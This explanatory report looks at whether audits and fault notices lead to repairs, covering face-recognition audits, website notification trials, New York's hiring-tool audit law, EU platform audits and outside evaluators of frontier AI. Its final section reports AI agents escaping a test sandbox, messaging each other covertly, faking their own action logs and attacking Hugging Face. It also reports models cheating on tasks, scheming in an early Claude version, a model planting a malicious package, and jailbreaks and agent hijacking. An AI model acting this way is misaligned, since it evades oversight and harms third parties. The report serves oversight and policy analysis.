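The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody had tested their software in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The companies also differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked Microsoft and IBM partly for their market share, while the follow-up added Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. Even if the named companies had been chosen at random, five companies would be too few to settle whether naming had an effect.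 There are ten ways to choose three companies out of five, so if naming had no effect, the three named companies would still be the best three one time in ten.

The effects of public naming and the private warning are also hard to separate. IBM released its new version 66 days after the warning and only two weeks after the newspaper article, so it had probably started work before the public knew anything, though it knew publication was coming. Microsoft and Face++ took just over six months.

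Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. The researchers did not give the companies their set of portraits, but the paper described it well enough for anyone to rebuild it. IBM made its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini's test also left out some results. It excluded any face that the software failed to detect, so a product that skipped difficult faces would have scored better.

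In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a broader test of a different task, judging whether two photographs show the same person. It examined 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. This does not contradict the improvement in labelling men and women, but it means that the improvement cannot be generalised to face recognition as a whole. The NIST test is now seven years old, so it is weak evidence about products on sale today.

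### Naming as a penalty

Publishing a company's name next to a bad result makes the result more damaging to the company, as happened when press releases named American employers with unsafe workplaces. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several rivals at once adds pressure, because each can lose customers to a rival that fixes its product first. This is plausible, but no experiment has compared naming one company with naming several.

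Publicly naming a company does not always get it to fix its product's faults. When the American Civil Liberties Union audited Amazon's face-recognition software and published the results, Amazon defended the technology. Fixing a fault can also cause new harm. To make its training data more diverse, IBM assembled a collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to that use.

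In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon stopped police from using its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. These decisions followed nationwide protests over racial justice, more than two years after the audit. The audit at most gave campaigners some of their evidence. The decisions probably did more than the technical repairs to limit harm from police use, since police can still misuse a more accurate product.

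### Notices sent by lottery

Experiments with website notices avoid most of these problems. Researchers choose at random which operators to tell about a fault, and the senders of the notices have no power to punish anyone. Researchers then scan every site in both groups the same way, so the result doesn't depend on what operators say they did. These trials are therefore some of the closest randomized evidence on how people who run technology respond to information alone.

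One early trial concerned Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. Three weeks after the flaw became public in April 2014, researchers scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable and found 4,648 contacts responsible for them. They emailed a random half at once and the other half nine days later.

Within a day, 20.6% of the first group had patched at least one server on their list, compared with 10.8% of those still waiting. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, a gap of about 13 points (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 15). Both groups reached about 57% within a couple of weeks of the second round of emails. Patching one server was enough to count, so the share of servers patched may have been lower.

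All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed and had tried to deal with it. They most often explained that they had missed the servers in question or did not control them. So for some, the useful part of the email was the list of machines. Seventeen volunteers are too few to show how common this was.

Later trials varied the message. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified operators about several faults, including industrial control systems exposed to the internet. More detailed messages led to more repairs, but reminders had no effect. In their survey, 46% of respondents had already known about the fault, so knowing about it had not been enough to make them fix it.

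### Letters, lawyers and fines

The largest effects come from Germany. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, 2020) wrote to owners of websites that used Google Analytics, a visitor-tracking tool, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. German data-protection authorities consider leaving this setting off a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, and a German court had recently agreed.

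The study covered 4,594 owners, who were randomly assigned to receive a letter, an email or nothing. The messages also varied at random in who signed them and which argument they made, giving 18 combinations and a control group. The table shows the share of owners who had fixed the problem about a month later, before any reminders.

| Group | Share repaired |
|---|---|
| No message | 7% |
| **Channel** | |
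| Email | 34% |
| Letter | 44% |
| **Sender** | |
| University computer scientists | 39% |
| Private citizen | 40% |
| University law group | 45% |
| **Argument** | |
| Harm to visitors' privacy | 30% |
| Breach of the GDPR | 43% |
| Breach of the GDPR, with possible fines | 50% |
| **Combinations** | |
| Weakest: email, computer scientists, privacy | 18% |
| Strongest: letter, law group, fines | 61% |

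Messages that mentioned only privacy raised repairs by about 23 points over the control group. Citing the law added another 13 points, and mentioning fines added a further 6 or 7. The privacy-only messages therefore achieved roughly half of the full effect, but even that may not be due to information alone, because German website owners had heard a lot about the new privacy law and knew that competitors could send them costly legal warnings. The weakest combination, which is probably closest to information alone, raised repairs by 11 points over no message, with a margin of about 8 either way.

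After a reminder and another month, 34% of owners in the weakest combination and 76% in the strongest had made the repair. Overall, 57% of notified owners had made it, compared with 9% of the control group. The reminders make the arguments harder to compare, because the researchers mistakenly sent the version about fines to everyone who had received a letter from the law group.

Maass and colleagues suggest that owners consider whether the sender could and would make trouble for them. This would explain why the law group did better than the computer scientists. It might also explain why the private citizen's messages worked about as well as the computer scientists', even though owners rated them the least trustworthy. An owner may suspect that a private citizen who sends a letter by post is preparing a lawsuit. The researchers did not collect data on this.

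The repairs lasted longer than the nurses' improved attendance in Rajasthan, which disappeared within months. Seven months after the study, only 3.5% of the repaired sites had the fault again. An owner has to change a setting only once, while a nurse has to decide to come to work every day. More than a third of the owners who complied removed Google Analytics, and a fifth of those surveyed had not known that it was on their site.

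However, Maass and colleagues acknowledge that shortening the addresses does little for privacy in practice. They chose this fault because the law was clear, it was simple to fix, and a scanner could detect it reliably.

### When nobody reads the message

Notices usually achieve much less when researchers send them automatically to huge numbers of sites. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes a campaign that sent 35,832 reports of security flaws, only 5.8% of which reached anyone. About 40% of the reports that an owner read led to a repair, or about 2.3% of all reports sent. After a month, three quarters of the sites were still vulnerable.

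*Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, by Utz, Michels and colleagues, describes a much larger trial involving 159,035 European websites in late 2021. A fifth of the sites received no email at first, and the rest received an email either with or without a warning about fines and other consequences.

| Fault | Repaired after a week: no email | Email, no warning | Email with warning |
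|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy policy | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Tracking cookies, no consent notice | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Tracking cookies set before consent | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Personal data sent without encryption | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Source code exposed to the public | 7.2% | 8.9% | 8.8% |

The emails raised the repair rate by less than two percentage points for every fault. For 44% of the notified sites, no email reached the recipient's mail server. Each email linked to a report on that site's faults, but recipients opened fewer than one in twenty of these reports. Other differences from the German trial probably mattered too. The emails were in English, and writing a privacy policy or setting up a consent notice takes more work than changing one setting.

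The warnings made no detectable difference among sites whose emails were delivered. This seems to conflict with the German result, but here the senders said openly that the emails were part of a scientific study, whereas the German senders concealed this until the end. Recipients may largely ignore a warning about fines when the sender is obviously only doing research.

Stronger consequences seem to produce more repairs. In May 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb notified more than 500 companies about their cookie notices as a step towards filing official complaints. According to Utz and colleagues, companies fixed 42% of the individual violations within 30 days, although 82% of the companies still had at least one problem. The study had no control group. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that an internet provider got better results by cutting off customers'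 connections until they fixed the fault than by emailing them.

### From a website setting to an AI model

An evaluator could reach the right person much more easily at a frontier developer than at a website, because there are few such developers and they have staff who handle outside reports. The tiny effects of mass emails are therefore a poor guide to how an AI company would respond to an evaluator's report of a fault. The German trial is a better guide to what happens once someone reads the message, but only for faults that are easy to fix.

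In that trial, the median time from an owner's first use of the researchers' checking tool to the repair was just over two hours. Suppose an owner sees a 1% chance of a 1,000-euro bill. By the deterrence condition, avoiding it justifies up to 10 euros' worth of effort, which is enough to change a setting. Some faults at AI companies also take little effort to fix, such as an exposed database or a filter that someone forgot to switch on.

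A fault in what a model has learned is harder to fix than a website setting. The developer may need to collect new data, retrain the model, check that nothing else has got worse and delay a release while rivals keep selling. Even for the narrow job of labelling faces, the three companies took between two and six months, and IBM's product still failed on one darker-skinned woman in six. Checking the repair is also harder. A scanner can read a website's setting directly, but a model that passes the auditor's test may still fail in situations the test didn't cover.

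A repair by an AI developer can spread much further, though. During the trial by Utz and colleagues, the number of sites with cookie violations suddenly dropped in every group, including the sites that had received no email, because Twitter had stopped setting a cookie through content embedded on those sites. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of other companies' products is in a similar position, so persuading that developer to fix a fault could achieve more than notifying all its customers.

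## Audits of algorithms required by law: New York hiring tools and EU platforms

New York City and the European Union legally require audits of algorithms. New York's law covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions, and the EU's covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Under both laws, the audited company or the maker of its software can choose and pay the auditor, as factories in Gujarat once did. The laws differ most in what can happen after a bad audit result.

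### What New York requires

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer one.

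The main result of the audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the most selected group. In an example from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues' *Auditing the Audits* (2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so

impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

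Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

Under a long-standing rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 does not forbid any ratio. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws, but other agencies enforce them. The department in charge of Local Law 144 checks only for the audit and the notices.

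The ratio can also mislead when the sample is small. With 100 men and 100 women, the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so a tool that treats men and women alike could easily produce that ratio by chance. The city does not require statistical significance.

For tools that give each applicant a score, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. Many employers set a much higher bar. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, but the 20 highest scorers are 14 men and 6 women. The published ratio would be 0.92 (48/52). If the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio for interviews is 0.43 (6/14).

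### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives equal weight to a tool's score and a manager's rating would seem to fall outside the law, while one that gives the score 51% of the weight would fall inside it, and outsiders cannot see which weights an employer uses.

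*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how this discretion affects compliance. In the law's first months, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These very low rates don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may have broken it, but it might also not use an automated tool, have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can confirm that an employer complied, but they would need legal powers to investigate before they could confirm a violation.

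Employers have good reason to stay in this grey area. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, with each day of use counted as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but an employer that sees a one in a thousand chance of paying it has an expected loss of only about $550.

Publishing a low impact ratio, on the other hand, gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost much more. In the deterrence condition, this legal risk raises c, the cost of complying, most of all for employers with the most biased tools. The employers the law most needs to reach therefore have the strongest reason to avoid the law.

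The published results are hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the impact ratios in the audits Wright's team collected were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may really have ratios that high, but employers with worse results may also have kept them private.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues ran a longer search, covering July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on it and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The search was hard because the city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. A job seeker would be very unlikely to find and compare these audits, whereas Los Angeles restaurants must post their hygiene grades in the window.

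The search found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies manage job applications with software that often includes some automated screening. But the 2% is not a compliance rate, because much of that software may fall outside the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This fits the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit reports many ratios. If every ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 18 ratios would have a 52% chance of having at least one below 0.8. All the low ratios appeared when auditors broke the results down by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-White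 group at less than four-fifths of the White rate, and the other sets had no clear pattern.

Many audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even for different kinds of job, so an audit may include hardly any of the posting employer's own applicants. It was often impossible to tell how many. Some reports from different employers seemed to contain results from the same analysis.

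If there is too little real data, auditors may use "test data", for which the city has set no standards. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in others the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Such an audit cannot detect bias in the tool because it does not measure the tool's effect on real applicants.

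One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool in any respect. The city does not approve auditors. It only requires them to be impartial, which means they cannot work for the employer or the tool's maker, have a financial stake in either, or have been involved in developing or using the tool.

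### Applicants missing from the calculation

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Auditors have to report the number of these applicants but leave them out of the impact ratios. The city does not let auditors use inferred data to replace the missing data.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these missing people could change the results. They took one group at a time and assumed that all the missing applicants belonged to it, leaving the other groups' selection rates unchanged. The group's selection rate would be lowest if the tool had rejected all the missing applicants and highest if it had selected them all.

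Suppose the earlier example had another 50 applicants of unknown sex.

| Assumption about the 50 applicants | Women who advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women, none advanced | 40 of 150 | 0.53 |
| All women, all advanced | 90 of 150 | 1.20 |

(A ratio above 1 means that women advanced more often than men.)

Under these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios for which the calculation was possible could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures show that a published ratio above 0.8 is often too uncertain to rule out bias, but neither is evidence that the tools were biased.

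### An enforcer that waits for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. But an applicant who never received a notice usually has no way to know that a tool was used. In its guidance, the city asks people to include the tool's name and type in their complaint, which only a well-informed applicant could do. The agency's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, links to a complaint form and recordings of briefings from 2023, but not to any list of audits.

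In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She said it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025.

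The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

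The comptroller's staff also repeated one of the department's checks. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. In the same material, the comptroller found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted their results. The comptroller's review was similar to a back-check in Gujarat, but it tested the regulator instead of the auditor. If all 17 violations were real, the department had caught about one in seventeen, but the comptroller called them only potential violations, and a full investigation might not confirm them all.

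The 32 companies are probably not typical, because the department took them from lists of employers whose published audits researchers had already found. These employers were making some visible effort to comply. The comparison doesn't cover employers that had published nothing, where the worst violations are likely to be.

DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged these audits. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose employer sells audits under the law, the department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. It agreed to track complaints properly, check whether companies renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined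 to investigate why there were so few complaints, look for violations that nobody had complained about, or follow up fully on the problems the comptroller had found.

Those refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints raises p, the chance of detection in the deterrence condition, only for the few employers about whom someone complains. An employer that hides its tool well enough to avoid complaints is no more likely to be caught than before.

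Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026 and has enforced the city's consumer and labour laws much more aggressively. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans for 71 posts on top of about 450, a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. In October 2026 the department and two other city agencies announced that companies cannot escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

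This makes penalties under Local Law 144 more likely than they were under the old leadership, but they would still be for missing audits and notices, not for biased tools. In Illinois, civil rights law has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice of its use since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Employers there can therefore face consequences for the discrimination itself, although someone still has to detect it.

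### Did hiring become fairer?

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether New York's law reduces hiring discrimination, increases it or makes it harder to monitor. The studies by Wright's and Gerchick's teams describe audits and how easy they are to find, but neither compares hiring under the law with hiring at similar employers that it does not cover.

Even when employers repeat the audits, the results alone cannot show whether auditing improved the tools. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match only 13 to a report from 2024. Some of the newer audits seemed to use data from the same period as the older ones, while others mixed old data with new. Few gave the tool's version number. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the maker had improved the tool, different people had applied, or the auditor had chosen different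 data.

The law might have had good effects that do not appear in the audits. A software maker that sees a low ratio could fix its tool for every customer at once, and makers already have a reason to aim for 0.8 because of the federal rule of thumb. An employer might also drop its tool, which would satisfy the law without producing an audit. That would make hiring fairer only if whatever replaced the tool was less biased. Human recruiters can discriminate too, and no law makes employers publish impact ratios for them.

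City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. The study could provide some evidence, but unless it includes employers or jobs that the audit law doesn't cover, it will have the same difficulty separating that law's effect from other changes in hiring since 2023.

Local Law 144 arguably gave later laws something to build on. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with creating a market for auditors, providing a place to try out methods, and making more information about some hiring tools public. The faults they and Gerchick's team found are specific enough to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would keep them all on a public website in a standard format. They also recommend that old audits stay available when new ones appear.

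These changes would make the audits much easier to find and compare. They would help less with null compliance, because an employer that decides its tool is outside the law would have no audit to submit. A better fix for that would be to require every employer above a certain size to declare which hiring tools it uses and how much weight it gives them. A false declaration would then be a violation that the city could prove.

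### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Designated services therefore cannot decide for themselves whether the audit rules apply to them, as employers can under New York's law.

Each service must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor checks whether the service has met its duties under the Act, such as handling reports of illegal content, keeping a public archive of advertisements and reducing risks to children. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The Act bars fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten years in a row with the same platform and restricts the other services the auditor can sell to it. These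 rules resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat, but Europe's platforms and auditors are far more visible and may care more about their reputations.

The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to explain how it will carry them out or justify doing something else. The platform must later publish the audit and its response, though it may remove confidential information. New York does not require a reply to a bad result. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, but it must establish the violation itself, so a negative audit does not automatically lead to a fine.

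The first round of reports became public in late 2024, and auditors found that several of the largest platforms had failed to meet specific duties. Auditors paid by a platform can therefore report its failures, at least when a regulator might find the same ones.

The Commission's early cases do not seem to have depended on these audits. It opened its investigation of the social network X in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports were public. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, over its misleading "verified" badges, its advertising archive and the obstacles it created for researchers who wanted data. The Commission also opened an investigation of TikTok in April 2024, and that August TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos.

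Audits may have led to other repairs that never became a Commission case. Platforms' published responses list many promised changes, but a promise is a process measure, and some of the changes might have happened anyway. A control group would be hard to find because every designated service must be audited. Researchers could compare platforms just above 45 million users with those just below, as Johnson did with fines around the cutoff for press releases. But there are few such platforms, and crossing the threshold also brings risk assessments, data access for researchers and direct supervision by the Commission, so researchers could not tell how much of any improvement came from the audits.

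## Outside evaluators at frontier AI developers

Frontier developers can usually decide whether outsiders test their models, so each evaluation depends on an agreement about what the evaluator may see, when it may look and what it may publish. In the evaluations published in 2025 and 2026, outsiders found real faults and developers fixed some of them, occasionally within a day. None of these evaluations measured how much harm the fixes prevented.

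### Access, payment and publication

METR measures models' abilities and reviews developers' safety arguments, and Apollo Research tests models for deception. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for ways around a model's safeguards. UK AISI aims to inform governments about AI's risks and to help companies strengthen their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

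Some evaluators get much more access than customers do. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, it received unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that screen conversations. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that this access let the institute find weaknesses that would have been much harder for a real attacker to find.

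Taxpayers fund the two government institutes. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments but accepts free use of their models. For one investigation in 2026, that use was worth about $400,000.

METR refuses payment, but it does not always have full control over publication. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a review that METR did in early 2026. It did not use the veto, which would have been conspicuous because METR was free throughout to tell people that the review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review. The government institutes publish some of their own results, such as UK AISI's joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. However, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own blog posts for the security improvements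 that followed CAISI's work with the two companies in 2025.

Developers can also stop cooperating. In August 2026 the British AI minister defended voluntary testing but did not rule out making it compulsory, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### Attacks found before and after a release

The best-documented repairs concern ChatGPT Agent, a product OpenAI released in July 2025 that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI claimed its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of someone using the product to make a biological weapon. Several groups tested that claim by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give help it should refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many dangerous requests.

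| Tester | What it found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, before release | 7 universal attacks over four rounds | Patched all 7 |
| 16 testers with biosafety-related doctorates, before release | 16 submissions above OpenAI's risk threshold, out of 179 | Patched each one or decided on review that the content was allowed |
| CAISI, after release | 2 security flaws that an attacker could combine with a trick on the AI | Fixed them within one business day |

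When OpenAI released the product, it had patched UK AISI's seven attacks but had only promised to send the institute the updated system for further testing. In the wider collaboration, however, UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype from May to August 2025 as OpenAI strengthened it, and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, the institute could still find universal attacks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings that would probably have got a real attacker banned.

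UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This is better evidence than a developer's word that a problem is fixed, because the people who broke the system tested it again. But the institute's opinion appears in OpenAI's own account, without attack success rates from before and after the repairs. We also can't tell from seven known attacks how many others the testers missed. Measuring that would take an experiment with faults planted in advance.

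CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found two flaws in it while testing the released product. It first thought attackers could not use them, but then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they were logged into. Testing before release would not have been enough here, because even a skilled team with early access needed more time.

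Developers do not always send a corrected model back to the evaluator who found the fault. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it often schemed and deceived, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to a fault that it corrected in later versions, and it released one of those. Its evidence that the correction had worked came mainly from its own tests.

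### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A developer's safety argument can contain mistakes that no test of the model would reveal. In a 2025 report, Anthropic estimated a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with this conclusion but questioned parts of the argument.

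METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training rewards or penalises that text directly, the model may learn to omit suspicious reasoning while still behaving badly, and a monitor that reads the text will miss the problem. Anthropic first replied that it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

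Verification worked as intended here, because a routine question exposed an error in a claim that the rest of the argument relied on. Anthropic later disclosed how it had dealt with such pressure in three of its models. METR checked the other answers less thoroughly. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, to find out whether their accounts matched, but had spoken to only one when it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

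METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in the first draft of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the published version. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic resolved more issues than the difference between the two counts.

The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected to the company's evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities. That evidence relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But three had originally called this likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their minds after the company followed up. METR could not tell how much the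 follow-up had pressured them.

METR also had its own evidence from tests of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete. It found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though the two set-ups differed too much for a precise comparison.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. Most of the revisions improved the written argument rather than the model, so a count of resolved objections is a process measure, like the South African hospitals' scores on their accreditor's checklist. Some of METR's recommendations could reduce risk more directly, such as monitoring close to 100% of the activity in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, instead of 10%.

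The timing also limited what these reviews could prevent, because both models were already on sale. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used it for weeks without a major incident. A review that relies on such evidence cannot provide the same assurance before a release. METR did not publish its review of Anthropic's February claim about automated research until May 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

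### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

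OpenAI had several chances to stop its models before the attack. In late May, one team saw an agent (a model working through a task on its own) exchanging messages with other agents. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report describes what followed.

| Date | What OpenAI detected | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents probing the internal network and using a software server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop |
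| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of that server | Took the server offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Unusual internal activity, which staff then linked to Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

In June, monitoring detected the problem, but the people who saw the alert let the test continue. The repair in July failed almost at once. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents found a new way to leave each other messages and started getting onto the internet. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

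OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack.

The investigators also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The Decoder had reported that they were trying to steal the test's answers, but they had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of finding each other. They believed the scorer would read the records of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Hiding the answers more carefully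 would not have removed their main motive for the break-in.

Some agents learned to fake entries in the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) contained such entries. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but better ones would have been harder to spot. An evaluator who relies on a model's activity logs therefore has to check that the model has not altered them.

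The investigators also got fuller data by pressing for it. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a much fuller set. To test whether this set was complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

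Even so, the investigators had six days to get through more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors, sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. They accepted this risk because they could not have covered the material in time otherwise.

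OpenAI has since promised tighter isolation of its test systems, closer monitoring of models' reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents. METR and Redwood did not check these repairs. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, as well as the events in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. CrowdStrike, a security company advising OpenAI, helped validate the findings and identify improvements. That is useful, but the failed repair of early July suggests that an independent team also needs to try to break out of the repaired environment.

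### Tests that reach real systems

Testing a model's hacking ability means encouraging it to hack, so a badly isolated test can harm real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models under test entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. They carried on despite signs that the targets were real. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software library.

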